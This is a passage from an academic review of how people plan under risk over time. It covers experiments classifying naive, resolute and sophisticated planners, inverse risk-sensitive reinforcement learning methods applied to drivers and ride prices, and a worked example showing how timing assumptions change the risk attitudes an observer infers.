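Hey and Lotito tried to identify each person's type of planning. In one of their decision trees, going down pays £31 with probability 0.25 and £1 otherwise. Going up leads to a second choice with probability 0.25 and pays nothing otherwise. The second choice is between £30 for certain and £50 with probability 0.8.

Many people prefer the certain £30 in that second choice. From the start, though, the same two options are a 0.25 chance of £30 and a 0.2 chance of £50, and many of the same people prefer the chance of £50. Economists call this reversal the common ratio effect. Suppose a person has these preferences and also prefers the 0.2 chance of £50 to going down. If she is naive, she goes up intending to take the £50 gamble, then takes the £30 instead. Whatever happens, she ends up with £1 less than she would have had from a similar gamble available by going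 down. A precommitted ("resolute") planner goes up and keeps to the £50 gamble. A sophisticated planner foresees that she would switch to the £30, so she goes down.

Fifty students at the University of York made choices in twelve decision trees and bid for the right to play them. The bids help identify what type of planner each student is. Naive and resolute people value a tree equally because both expect to follow their plan, whereas a sophisticated person expects less from the tree. Hey and Lotito fitted rank-dependent utility to each student's 24 answers to see which type of planner explained them best.

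Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used a different task with 71 participants in Rome. Participants divided €40 between two branches, one of which was then selected at random. They then divided the money on that branch between two more, and could earn only what they had put on the final branch. Hey and Panaccione also added a fourth type, the myopic planner, who treats the first division as if it were the last.

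With a fairly typical set of preferences, and one branch having a probability of 0.8 at each stage, naive and resolute planners both start by putting €32.92 on the likelier branch. The sophisticated planner starts by putting €29.23 on it, and the myopic planner €27.60. If that branch comes up, the resolute planner puts €29.38 of the €32.92 on the likelier second branch, while the naive planner puts only €22.71 on it.

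The counts below show how many people each type fitted best. "Clear departures" are people whose answers differed significantly from expected utility. They are singled out because the types make identical choices under expected utility.

| Experiment | People | Naive | Resolute | Sophisticated | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito, everyone | 50 | 25 | 20 | 5 | not included |
| Hey and Lotito, clear departures | 28 | 15 | 12 | 1 | not included |
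| Hey and Panaccione, everyone | 71 | 9 | 39 | 16 | 7 |
| Hey and Panaccione, clear departures | 35 | 2 | 24 | 7 | 2 |

The share of participants classed as naive was half in York but 13 per cent in Rome, so neither figure can serve as a general estimate. The classification of each person is also uncertain. Hey and Lotito note that people give a different answer to the same question between a quarter and a third of the time. In Rome, the best-fitting type did not fit significantly better than the others for 35 of the 71 participants. Both experiments also gave people a lot of time to think. The York students had 15 minutes for each set of four trees, and Hey and Lotito suspect that they used it to work out a strategy and commit to it.

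The York results are also relevant to nested evaluation. Hey and Lotito fitted two versions of the sophisticated planner. In one, the planner carries the full distribution of later outcomes back to the start. In the other, she replaces each later choice with the sure amount she values equally. This second version is nested evaluation with rank-dependent utility in place of CVaR. Only five students were best described by either version. Hey and Panaccione didn't include a nested planner among their four types.

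### Tests of the principles behind each planner

A different approach is to test the principles that each kind of planner breaks. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) did this in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, using real money and giving different trees to different groups. Three of their four principles matter here:

- Timing independence: people choose the same option whether they commit before a chance event or choose after it.
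- Separability: a choice doesn't depend on past events or on outcomes that can no longer happen.
- Reduction of compound lotteries: people treat a risk that takes two draws like a single draw with the same overall odds.

A resolute planner violates separability because her choice depends on a plan made for branches that can no longer occur. A nested planner violates reduction, as we saw in the example of a loss decided by either one draw or two. Naive and sophisticated planners who apply a risk measure afresh at each step violate timing independence.

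Of the four principles, only timing independence failed. This suggests that people re-evaluate when they reach the later choice, which is hard to reconcile with the resolute majority in Rome. But a test that finds no violation may be too weak to detect one, and group averages can hide a minority of resolute or nested planners. *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence* also reports that timing independence fails. The evidence on reduction is more mixed. *When Allais meets Ulysses*, which gave the different trees to the same people, found violations that depended on the size of the probabilities.

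### Losses on paper and losses already settled

Earlier experiments with two rounds of betting produced conflicting results about what people plan. According to Heimer and colleagues, Barkan and Busemeyer found in 2003 that people planned to bet more after a loss than after a gain, whereas Ploner (2017) and Andrade and Iyer (2009) found the reverse. In all three studies, people actually took more risk after a loss. Barkan and Busemeyer, like Ploner, made everyone take the first bet, so their participants include people who would otherwise have declined it. Two bets also give people little opportunity to build a skewed gamble, which may be why the longer experiments found a clearer preference for loss-exit plans.

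But people don't always take more risk after losing. Thaler and Johnson found in 1990 that they do if the next gamble offers a chance to break even, while Shiv and colleagues found in 2005 that people became more cautious after losses. In 2016 Alex Imas, one of Heimer's co-authors, proposed an explanation he called the realisation effect. When a person has a paper loss, which is one she hasn't yet settled, such as a fall in the price of shares she still owns, she considers it together with the next gamble and takes more risk. Once she has sold the shares or handed over the money, the loss is realised. Her reference point moves to what she has left, and she takes less risk. Imas's experiments supported both predictions.

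Barberis's naive gambler keeps betting after losing the first bet. If the same gambler settled the loss and her reference point reset, she would refuse the next bet, even though her loss aversion and probability weighting were unchanged.

The skew of the next gamble also matters. Heimer and colleagues cite two later experiments, by Nielsen and by Merkle and colleagues, in which people stopped chasing losses when the available risk had a negative skew. In Heimer and colleagues' own experiments, people didn't have to pay their losses until they stopped gambling, so the results don't imply that people would chase losses they had to pay after every round. A model of sequential choice has to include when a person settles gains and losses, because two people with the same wealth and past losses may otherwise appear to have different attitudes to risk.

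### From small bets to physical hazards

All these experiments involve money, mostly small amounts, and none puts anyone in physical danger. The trading data involve larger stakes but come from people who chose to speculate on currencies, 82 per cent of them men. Applying the results to a driver therefore requires assumptions that none of these studies tests.

A gambler who has lost can hope to win the money back, and the urge to break even drives much of the reversal. A driver who crashes usually has no chance to recover the loss. Lost time might affect drivers as lost money affects gamblers, because a driver running late can regard the delay as a paper loss and speed up to recover it. But the experiments don't show that people treat minutes like dollars, or that they would risk injury to recover either.

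Another difference is that participants in Heimer and colleagues' experiments knew that each bet had an even chance, whereas drivers learn about rare dangers mainly from experience. Heimer and colleagues cite research finding that people respond less to rare events when they have to learn the probabilities than when they are told them. CPT explains loss-exit plans partly by the extra weight people give to small stated probabilities, so that part of the explanation may not apply to drivers. Currency traders also have to learn the odds, and they still moved their loss limits and took gains early, so drivers could change their plans in a similar way for a different reason.

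A driver also can't always stop between one risk and the next. When she is halfway past a lorry, dropping back may be as dangerous as continuing. If she continues, an observer can't tell whether she is keeping to her plan or has changed her mind too late.

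## Inverse methods and the timing assumption each one makes

The forward model in an inverse method predicts actions from preferences, using an assumption about how people plan. If that model cannot represent a change of mind, the method can only treat such a change as random error or a different preference.

Two groups published inverse methods for risk-sensitive people in 2017, both using forward models that evaluate risk step by step. A 2025 method instead applies a utility function to the total outcome.

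### Inferring a risk envelope from single choices

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) models people who judge costs by an unknown coherent risk measure. Every such measure is a worst-case expectation over a risk envelope, so the method estimates the envelope directly, without assuming beforehand that the person uses CVaR or any other particular measure.

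The simplest version uses single choices, recorded as a list of situations and the action the person took in each. The observer knows the loss each action would produce under every possible event, but not how much weight the person gives each event.

Suppose a driver chooses how far to stay behind another car. If the car ahead brakes, the best gap is 40 metres, and otherwise it is 20. Her cost is the square of the distance between her gap and the best one. If she minimised her expected cost with a braking probability of q, she would leave a gap of 20 + 20q metres. The observer sees her leave 26. The method then takes three steps:

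1. It finds the probabilities under which a small change in the gap would not change the expected cost. Here only q = 0.3 qualifies.
2. Among the probabilities that qualify, it finds the highest expected cost of the observed action. A gap of 26 costs 196 if the car brakes and 36 if it doesn't, so this is 0.3 × 196 + 0.7 × 36 = 84.
3. It rules out all probabilities that would make the observed action cost more than this. Any q above 0.3 would, so her envelope contains none of them.

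The last step is valid because the driver's worst-case cost at 26 metres is the expected cost under some distribution that passes the first step. The figure from the second step is therefore at least as high as that worst case, and no distribution in her envelope gives a higher expected cost than the worst case. The constraints and the expected cost are linear in the probabilities, so a computer can solve each case quickly as a linear program. With several events, each observed choice rules out more distributions, but the remaining set always contains the true envelope, so the estimate can overstate her worst-case cost but not understate it.

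If the true probability of braking is 0.1, a risk-neutral driver leaves 22 metres. A driver who leaves 26 metres behaves as if the probability were three times as high, which fits CVaR with α = 1/3. It also fits a risk-neutral driver who wrongly believes the probability is 0.3. The envelope combines dislike of risk with beliefs about the odds, and we can't separate the two from this choice.

Some choices do not narrow the range of possible q. At a gap of 30 metres, both events have a cost of 100, so every q gives the same expected cost.

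In a simulation with three possible events, the estimated envelope came close to the true one after about 20 choices. Singh and colleagues later proved that predictions become exact as the number of choices grows, provided that the situations cover the whole range densely and the costs are strictly convex in the action. The theorem concerns predicted actions, so the estimated envelope could still be larger than the true one.

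If the observer doesn't know the costs either, she writes them as a weighted sum of features, such as distance and smoothness. The unknown weights multiply the unknown probabilities, so the method treats each product as one unknown to keep the problem linear. It then adds up the products to recover the weights and probabilities separately. The estimated products may not factor exactly into weights and probabilities, so Singh and colleagues suggest checking whether the corners of the estimated set imply similar weights.

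### Preparing and reacting

Driving is a sequence of choices, so Majumdar and colleagues also give their driver a short plan. In their game, a leading car picks a new speed at random every 2 seconds, and the participant follows it. Before each change she *prepares*, for example by dropping back. Once she sees the new speed she *reacts*. She minimises

cost of preparing + ρ(cost of reacting),

and after the reaction she plans again. Because each plan contains only one uncertain event, applying the risk measure once to the total gives the same answer as applying it step by step.

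The observer sees how the driver reacted to the speed the leader chose, but her preparation also depended on how she would have reacted to the other speeds. No uncertainty remains in the model after the leader has chosen, so Majumdar and colleagues first use an ordinary inverse method to estimate the cost weights from the observed reactions. They then use these weights to compute her reactions to the other speeds, which completes the plan that the linear program needs.

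Ten people played the game with a joystick. On a minute of test data, the method predicted the distance to the leader better than a risk-neutral model for eight of them, by about 30 per cent in the best case. For participant 9, its error was 11.6, compared with 5.6 for the risk-neutral model, because the estimated envelope covered almost every possible distribution. This failure nearly cancels the gains, so the average errors over all ten people are 5.9 for the method and 6.0 for the risk-neutral model.

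Participants also had a bar on the screen that counted down to the next change of speed. Majumdar and colleagues think cautious drivers might keep a large, steady distance without it, instead of dropping back before each change. They note that the method can't detect a change in a driver's attitude to risk. If a driver starts cautious and becomes risk-neutral halfway through, the method still classes her as cautious because it never restores a distribution it has ruled out.

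### Looking two manoeuvres ahead

Singh and colleagues extended the model in 2018 to a driver who considers several uncertain events in advance. From this point the timing assumption matters. They chose nested evaluation, so for two events the driver minimises

ρ( C₁ + ρ(C₂) ),

where C₁ and C₂ are her costs over the first and second intervals. She uses the same envelope for both.

The linear program no longer works here because each branch the observer didn't see contains a later choice with unseen branches of its own, and the conditions for an optimal action become nonlinear in the unknowns. Singh and colleagues fix the directions of the envelope's faces in advance and estimate only how far to move each face inwards. In their driving study, this means estimating an upper and a lower limit on the probability of each of the leader's four manoeuvres. CVaR is the special case in which each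 lower limit is zero and each upper limit is the true probability divided by α, capped at 1.

The calculation runs as follows:

1. Group the driver's recorded steering and acceleration into a short list of typical trajectories.
2. For the second interval, apply the risk measure to the cost of each trajectory in every situation that the first interval could lead to.
3. Combine the results for each situation into one number, add the cost of the first interval, and apply the risk measure again.
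4. Turn the resulting score of each first trajectory into a probability that the driver chooses it.
5. Adjust the limits on the envelope and the cost weights until the recorded choices are as likely as possible.

The third step is a "soft" version of the risk-averse Bellman equation. For a first trajectory u, the score is

τ(u) = ρ( C₁(u) + softmin over u′ of τ(u′) ), with softmin f = −log Σ exp(−f).

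The softmin replaces the ordinary minimum over later trajectories u′ and makes the score vary smoothly with the parameters, which the search in the last step requires. It is never higher than the smallest cost. Two continuations that each cost 3 have a softmin of about 2.3, while for costs of 3 and 10 it is almost exactly 3. The modeled driver therefore prefers situations that leave several good options.

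The probability of choosing trajectory u is proportional to exp(−β τ(u)). A driver with a high β nearly always takes the best trajectory, and one with a low β chooses more erratically. With β = 1, she chooses a trajectory with a score of 2 over one with a score of 3 about 73 per cent of the time. The softmin, however, evaluates her later choices as if β were 1. If the observer sets β to another value, the modelled driver misjudges how erratic she will be in the next interval.

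This version no longer guarantees that the estimate contains the true envelope. The short list of trajectories also means that the modelled driver picks one trajectory for a whole 1.5-second interval. The leader begins its manoeuvre 0.7 seconds into that interval, so she can't adjust to what she sees until the next one. The fitted model can therefore represent preparation but not reaction within the interval.

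### A consistent measure with a moving horizon

Nested evaluation normally means that a person never wants to abandon her plan, but the driver in this model can abandon hers because she plans only two intervals ahead. After carrying out the first interval, she solves a new problem that includes a third interval she hadn't considered.

Suppose the road narrows in the third interval. If she hasn't opened a gap by then, she incurs a cost of 10, while opening one during the second interval has a cost of 1. When she first plans, she sees only two intervals and intends to stay close in both. One interval later, she sees the narrow stretch and drops back. Nothing in the example is uncertain, so her risk measure can't be the reason she changed her plan.

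Such a driver is consistent about risk but naive about her own horizon. Her plans and actions would show a reversal much like that of a naive CVaR planner. Singh and colleagues use a short horizon partly because the number of branches grows quickly with each event, but they also cite evidence that people look only a short way ahead in uncertain situations. They treat each interval in the data as a separate choice because the horizon moves.

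### The driving-simulator study

Ten people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated car, following an "erratic driver" as closely as possible without a collision. Every 1.5 seconds the leading car did nothing, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not the probabilities. After about a minute of practice, each person drove for one minute to provide data for fitting the model and another minute for testing it.

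The cost had six features, which penalised getting too close to the leader, falling too far behind, driving at a different speed, accelerating unevenly, drifting sideways from the leader and leaving the road. The fitted driver chose from 15 trajectories in the first interval and 5 in the second.

Singh and colleagues compared their risk-sensitive model with an otherwise identical risk-neutral one. The table shows how much lower the risk-sensitive model's errors were on the test data, starting with the participant whose following-distance error fell most. A negative number means the risk-neutral model did better.

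| Participant | Following distance, % | Relative forward speed, % |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| 9 | 18.6 | 17.1 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 10.4 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 12.7 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | −0.3 |

The average improvement in following distance is about 11 per cent. Participant 2, who showed the largest improvement, stayed about six car lengths behind the leader. Her estimated envelope put the probability of braking between 0.5 and 0.85, well above the true 0.3. At one point the cars came within four lengths and she braked. The risk-sensitive model had assigned her braking a probability of about 0.89, while the most likely trajectory in the risk-neutral model would have brought the cars closer. The risk-sensitive model did worse at a few moments when the cars were five or six lengths apart and a collision was unlikely.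 Singh and colleagues attribute this to slight overfitting.

Participant 4 followed at about three car lengths, and the two models predicted her driving about equally well. Participant 5 is harder to interpret. Her envelope gives braking a very low probability and leaves a wide range for acceleration, yet she often braked early to keep her distance. Her estimated cost weights also differ greatly between the two models (0.64 and 0.23 for falling too far behind), so the weights and the envelope may be compensating for each other. This is less likely for participant 2, whose weights are similar in both models. Singh and colleagues use her case to argue that adjusting the costs alone can't reproduce risk-averse driving.

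The comparison is weaker evidence about risk than it looks, because the risk-neutral model used the true probabilities, which nobody had told the participants. A risk-neutral participant who believed after a minute of practice that the leader brakes half the time would also leave a large gap. A risk-neutral model with fitted probabilities would have tested this explanation, but the study doesn't include one.

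The study also does not test the timing assumption, because Singh and colleagues compare nested evaluation with the expectation but not with a coherent measure of the total cost. The difference between nested evaluation and such a measure over two 1.5-second intervals might have been too small to detect in a minute of driving.

### Losses measured against expectations

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, start from prospect theory. They assume that the observer knows the rewards and probabilities and wants to learn how the person values gains and losses. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues present the same approach in a shorter conference paper from the same year, *Gradient–Based Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*.

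Their value function has the familiar shape, with one slope and one exponent for gains and another pair for losses. They use it in an unusual place, however. The person values an uncertain payoff Y at the amount z for which

E[ v(Y − z) ] = 0.

The reference point is the valuation z itself, so a payoff above z counts as a gain and a payoff below z counts as a loss. If a gamble has an even chance of paying 0 or 100, and v is linear on each side of z but twice as steep for losses, then 0.5 × (100 − z) = 0.5 × 2z, and z is about 33. A person who values the gamble at about 33 is disappointed by any smaller payoff, even though it leaves her no poorer than before.

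Over several steps, Y is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which the person evaluates by the same rule. This is nested evaluation with a new one-step measure. The rule is monotone, and adding a sure amount to Y adds the same amount to z, so evaluations are consistent over time and the three types of planner make the same choices.

In the forward model, an agent learns these values from experience. After each step, it adds the reward to the discounted value of its best next action, then subtracts the value it had given the action it took. The result, called the temporal difference, is positive after a pleasant surprise and negative after a disappointment. The agent passes this difference through v before adjusting its estimate, so disappointments can count for more than pleasant surprises. Ratliff and Mazumdar assume that the person has finished learning before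 the observer starts recording her choices.

Unlike Barberis's gambler, this one isn't influenced by her past winnings. If her valuation is steeper for losses than for gains, with the same exponent for both, she gives an even one-dollar bet a negative value whatever has happened so far. She therefore never enters the casino, like the gambler whose reference point moves before every bet. The model also lacks general probability weighting, although Ratliff and Mazumdar note that their valuation can imitate it when there are only two outcomes. In the example above, a value of 33 is equivalent to treating the even chance of getting nothing as two in three.

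They describe the resulting measures as convex, meaning that a mix of two payoffs is never worth less to the person than the average of their values. This is not true for the S-shaped value function typical of people. For example, let v be the square root of a gain and minus the square root of a loss, and let three events be equally likely. The payoffs (−4, 1, 1) and (1, −4, 1) both have a value of 0, but half of each pays (−1.5, −1.5, 1), which has a value below 0. The measure is still time consistent, because time consistency requires only monotone steps, but a modeller can't assume that this person likes to diversify.

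To invert the model, they search for the slopes and exponents that make the recorded actions most likely. In the model, as in the driving study, better actions are exponentially more probable. The search requires calculating how every action's value responds to a small change in each parameter, and they prove that solving a second equation similar to Bellman's gives this. Because the usual prospect-theory curve is infinitely steep at the reference point, they use a slightly shifted version, while Mazumdar and colleagues use a logarithmic one. The search can stop at a solution that is only locally best, so they run it from five random starting points and keep the best result.

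### Tests on a grid and on ride prices

The first test uses a small grid on which an agent tries to reach a rewarding square and avoid a penalized one. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.93. Ratliff and Mazumdar simulated agents with five different attitudes to risk, recorded 1,000 runs of each, and fitted the model. The estimated action probabilities differed from the true ones by 1 to 5 percentage points on average for prospect-type agents, and the fitted model always reproduced the agent's most likely path.

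A harder test fitted the wrong kind of value function to 10,000 samples from an agent that was loss-averse, cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses. The fitted function was exponential, so it couldn't bend in opposite directions for gains and losses. Its average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a prospect-type function, but it still produced the right path. Matching a path is therefore weak evidence that the method has found the right attitude to risk. In a similar test by Mazumdar and colleagues, a logarithmic function fitted to a prospect-type agent overstated the agent's risk aversion.

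The error fell roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes about four times as many runs. Ratliff and Mazumdar acknowledge that this is a serious limitation for research on people. The York experiment on planning types, for example, had 24 answers from each student.

Their second example concerns passengers who can take a ride now or wait for the price to fall. It uses price records from Washington, D.C., collected every three minutes over two weeks in November 2016, and published travel times for one route at five in the morning. The price was the normal fare multiplied by about 1, 1.4, 1.8 or 2.2. The probability that the price stayed the same over the next three minutes was 0.88 at the normal fare and 0.55 at the highest level. A passenger's satisfaction with the ride falls as she waits, and at the end she must take it at the current price.

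The prices and travel times are real, but the passengers are simulated. Ratliff and Mazumdar chose each passenger's value function, generated her choices from it and then recovered her behaviour with an average error of at most about 1 percentage point. This shows that the search works when the forward model is correct, but not that passengers judge prices in this way. Human data would be better evidence of that, such as data from the sequential investment task to which Shen and colleagues applied a closely related model in 2014.

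Singh and colleagues object that Ratliff and Mazumdar fix the form of the risk measure and value function in advance and must re-solve the whole planning problem for every set of parameters, which is slow in large problems. Ratliff and Mazumdar criticise the earlier driving method for not separating the reward from the way the person makes decisions, whereas their own method's slopes and exponents are easy to interpret. Both objections are fair, but neither concerns time. Both groups use step-by-step evaluation without testing it against an alternative.

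### A utility function for the total

*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) models a person who maximises the expected utility of her total return instead of evaluating it step by step. The observer knows the rewards and tries to learn the utility function.

Such a person's choices can depend on what she has already received. Suppose someone needs 100 euros for a train ticket and has no use for any other amount. She can take 50 euros for certain or an even chance of 100. She takes the sure amount if she already has 50 euros, but gambles if she has nothing, because 50 would not buy the ticket. A model whose policy depends only on the ordinary state has to predict the same action in both cases. Lazzati and Metelli therefore let the policy also depend on the reward so far, as the target method does for CVaR.

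Expected utility is time consistent, so precommitted, naive and sophisticated planners again behave alike. The method can describe someone who takes more risk after a loss if she would have planned to do so from the start, but not if she had planned to stop.

Behaviour in one environment rarely identifies a single utility function, so the natural answer to the inverse problem is the set of all utility functions compatible with that behaviour. For example, a person with an empty wallet might prefer an even chance of 100 euros to a sure 50. If her utility is 0 for 0 euros and 1 for 100 euros, then her utility for 50 euros is at most 0.5, and every value up to 0.5 explains her choice equally well.

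These functions can imply different decisions in a new choice. If the chance of winning 100 falls to 0.4, someone whose utility for 50 is 0.45 takes the sure amount, while someone whose utility for it is 0.2 still gambles. An observer who picked one compatible function at random could therefore predict wrongly, however much data the observer had from the first environment. Lazzati and Metelli prove that such transfer can fail. They also show how observing the same person in several environments helps. If the person takes the sure 50 in the second choice, their utility for it must lie between 0.4 and 0.5, because only those values fit both observations.

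Two algorithms handle limited data. One checks whether a given utility function is compatible with the demonstrations, and the other searches for a compatible function. The experiments are a proof of concept for the model and the algorithms, and do not compare all the ways people might plan.

### Inverting CVaR of the total and prospect theory

None of these methods infers α for a person who applies CVaR once to her total outcome. The utility method comes close in the precommitted case. Once such a planner has set her target s, she acts as if her utility rises linearly up to s and is flat beyond it. An observer could fit a utility function of this shape and take the point where it flattens as her target. If the totals vary continuously, α is then the probability that her best plan ends below the target.

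The approach fails when the observer combines data across environments, because a CVaR planner keeps the same α but chooses a new target for each problem. If every payoff rises by 10, so does her target. The old utility function is flat in that range, so it predicts that she is indifferent among the new payoffs. Data from several environments narrow the set of utility functions only if the person uses the same function in all of them. Naive and sophisticated CVaR planners have no fixed target, so an inverse method would have to include their later choices in its forward model.

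Cumulative prospect theory applied to the total is harder, because no single utility function reproduces the distorted probabilities. The forward problem is also slow to solve. Hu and colleagues needed seven hours for 50 bets, so a search that tried 100 sets of parameters one after another would take about a month. Shorter problems are manageable. Hey and Lotito's analysis of their York data is in effect an inverse method of this kind, with rank-dependent utility in the forward model. They could compare several types of planner because their trees had only two decisions and the students' bids provided information that choices alone would not.

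That makes theirs the only method in the table below that infers the type of planner from the data instead of fixing it in advance.

| Method | Evaluation rule | Planner type | What the method infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues | Coherent measure over one coming event | Plans for one event, then plans again | Risk envelope and cost weights |
| Singh and colleagues | Nested coherent measure over two coming events | Consistent within each plan, but replans over a moving horizon | Limits of the risk envelope and cost weights |
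| Ratliff and Mazumdar; Mazumdar and colleagues | Step-by-step valuation, with losses measured from the valuation itself | Consistent, so all three types coincide | Slopes and exponents for gains and losses |
| Lazzati and Metelli | Expected utility of the total | Consistent, with the reward so far included in the state | Utility functions compatible with the behaviour |
| Hey and Lotito | Rank-dependent utility, mostly of the total | Naive, resolute or sophisticated, whichever fits best | Planner type, utility and probability weighting |

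## How the same choices yield different risk attitudes

An invented example shows how much an observer's assumption about timing can change the risk attitude he infers. A shopkeeper stores goods worth 100 in a cellar beside a river. The river rises tonight with probability 0.1. If it rises, it floods the cellar with probability 0.1, and a flood destroys all the goods. The chance of a loss is therefore 0.01, and the expected loss is 1. She is willing to pay up to 4 beforehand to move the goods somewhere safe.

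### One payment, four readings

The observer knows the odds, the value of the goods and the payment of 4. We assume for now that the shopkeeper can do nothing once the river has risen. Because she has no later choice to anticipate, she would pay the same amount whether she was a precommitted, naive or sophisticated planner.

If she applies CVaR once to the total, avoiding the possible loss is worth 0.01 × 100 / α = 1/α to her. Setting this equal to 4 gives α = 0.25.

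If she uses nested CVaR, she first values the dangerous state at 0.1 × 100 / α = 10/α. She reaches that state with probability 0.1, so the hazard is worth 0.1 × (10/α) / α = 1/α² at the start. The same payment then implies α = 0.5.

For prospect theory, assume that value is linear in money. Loss aversion then has no effect, because the payment and the flood are both losses and the multiplier cancels. All her caution must come from probability weighting. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived a function that is convenient here:

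w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^k), with k between 0 and 1.

At k = 1 there is no distortion. A smaller k raises the weight of probabilities below about 0.37 and lowers the weight of those above it. If she applies prospect theory to the total, 100 × w(0.01) = 4, so

k = ln(−ln 0.04) / ln(−ln 0.01) = 1.169 / 1.527 ≈ 0.77.

If she folds it back one step at a time, she weights the loss by w(0.1) × w(0.1). This must equal 0.04, so w(0.1) = 0.2 and k = 0.476 / 0.834 ≈ 0.57.

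| Observer's model | What the payment of 4 implies | Inferred attitude |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR of the total | 1/α = 4 | α = 0.25 |
| Nested CVaR | 1/α² = 4 | α = 0.5 |
| Prospect theory, applied to the total | w(0.01) = 0.04 | k ≈ 0.77 |
| Prospect theory, folded back | w(0.1)² = 0.04 | k ≈ 0.57 |

All four models fit the payment exactly. If the shopkeeper applies her rule to the total, an observer who assumes step-by-step evaluation underestimates her risk aversion under CVaR and overestimates how much she distorts probabilities under prospect theory. The errors differ because nesting CVaR increases the weight on a remote loss, while folding back prospect theory reduces it. With α = 0.25, a nested planner would pay 16 to avoid the hazard, while someone who folds back prospect theory with k = 0.77 would pay only about 2.3.

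The step-by-step readings also depend on how many steps the observer assumes. If he divides the same 1 per cent chance into n equally likely stages, nested CVaR gives α = 4^(−1/n), which is 0.63 for three stages and 0.71 for four. With four stages, folded-back prospect theory can't explain the payment. Each stage has a probability of about 0.32, which Prelec's function can raise to at most 0.37, so she would pay no more than 1.8 whatever her k.

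A payment of four times the expected loss is realistic. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) studied the deductibles that 4,170 American households chose for car and home insurance. They estimate that households treat a 2 per cent chance of a claim as if it were 8 per cent, a 5 per cent chance as 11 per cent and a 10 per cent chance as 16 per cent. The multiplier falls from 4 to 1.6 as a claim becomes more likely. CVaR with a single α would keep the multiplier constant over this range, so the estimates look more like Prelec's function. However, they found that the standard weighting functions don't match the estimates closely either, and they note that they can't distinguish probability weighting from mistaken beliefs about the odds with their data.

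One payment isn't enough to separate probability weighting from the shape of the value function either. If the shopkeeper's value function has Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88 instead of being linear, the payment of 4 implies k = 0.68 under prospect theory applied to the total. Barseghyan and colleagues solve the same problem with more observations. A household's willingness to pay to reduce its deductible from $1,000 to $500 is consistent with many combinations of risk aversion and probability distortion, but each combination predicts a different payment for a further reduction to $250.

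The observer's model also determines which choices he treats as evidence about a person's risk attitude. *RA-PbRL* (2024), a paper on learning from people's comparisons, describes two policies with the same distribution of total reward. At α = 0.2, CVaR of the total is 0.41 for both, while nested CVaR is 0.33 for the first and 0.36 for the second. If a person always chooses the second policy, an observer who uses nested CVaR has evidence about her risk attitude, but one who uses CVaR of the total can only attribute the pattern to chance or to something outside the model.

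### What she would pay once the river has risen

Suppose the shopkeeper can also pay to move the goods after the river rises but before it floods. Each model that fitted the payment of 4 predicts how much she will pay at that point and how much she would have planned to pay if asked at the start.

| Model fitted to the payment of 4 | Most she plans to pay in danger | Most she pays on arrival |
|---|---|---|
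| CVaR of the total, precommitted | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR of the total, naive | 10 | 40 |
| Nested CVaR | 20 | 20 |
| Prospect theory applied to the total, naive | 27 | 15 |
| Prospect theory, folded back | 20 | 20 |

A planned payment of c means losing c with probability 0.1, so the CVaR of the total loss at α = 0.25 is 0.1c/0.25 = 0.4c. Risking a flood instead gives a CVaR of 4, so the planner intends to pay up to 10. This limit equals the expected loss once the river has risen, because all the outcomes in which it rises fall within the worst quarter. A precommitted planner keeps to this limit, but a naive planner applies α = 0.25 again after the river rises and values the remaining risk at 10/0.25 = 40.

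Under prospect theory applied to the total, the planned payment satisfies w(0.1) × c = w(0.01) × 100. With k = 0.77 the weights are 0.15 and 0.04, so c is about 27. After the river rises, the payment is no longer something she might have to make. It is certain, with a weight of 1, while the flood has a weight of only 0.15, so she pays at most 15. (A precommitted planner with the same preferences would still pay 27.)

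The same bad news therefore moves the two naive planners' willingness to pay for safety in opposite directions. The CVaR planner will now pay four times as much as she had planned, and the prospect-theory planner little more than half as much. An observer who knew only that each had paid 4 at the start could not tell them apart.

The direction doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Let g(p) be the weight a rule gives to a single possible loss with probability p. For CVaR, g(p) is p/α, up to a maximum of 1. If the danger has probability r and the loss then has probability q, the planned payment is proportional to g(qr)/g(r), and the payment on arrival to g(q). For CVaR, g(qr) is never greater than g(q) × g(r), so in hazards of this kind a naive planner never becomes less cautious on arrival. Prelec's function with k below 1 reverses the inequality:

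w(qr) > w(q) × w(r).

This follows from subproportionality, a property that Kahneman and Tversky introduced to explain the common ratio effect and that Prelec states for both gains and losses. *Risk in Time* (Epper and Fehr-Duda, 2024) uses this property to explain why a naive person who weights probabilities becomes less willing to gamble for a gain as the payment date approaches. For losses, her change in risk attitude reverses, so she becomes less willing to pay for protection.

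Under other reasonable assumptions about prospect theory, the shopkeeper still plans to pay more in danger than she pays on arrival. With the weighting function from the casino example and Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate for losses, δ = 0.69, a 1 per cent chance has a weight of almost exactly 0.04. She then plans to pay up to 23 in danger but pays up to 17 on arrival. Adding curvature to the value function in the Prelec version widens the gap, to about 30 as planned and 13 on arrival. The gap disappears only in the special case of power functions, w(p) = p^b, for which w(qr) equals w(q) × w(r). Prelec's wider family of functions includes these. With b = 0.70, she pays 4 at the start, plans to pay 20 in danger, and pays 20 on arrival.

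Nested CVaR and folded-back prospect theory also give 20, because both turn a 10 per cent chance of losing any amount into a sure cost equal to a fixed fraction of that amount. Applying such a rule twice turns 100 into 4 only if the fraction is one fifth, so the value after one step is 20. Any rule that works this way gives 20, whatever psychology lies behind it. Consistency over time doesn't by itself imply 20. A shopkeeper who maximises expected exponential utility and pays 4 at the start would pay about 29 in danger, as she had planned from the start.

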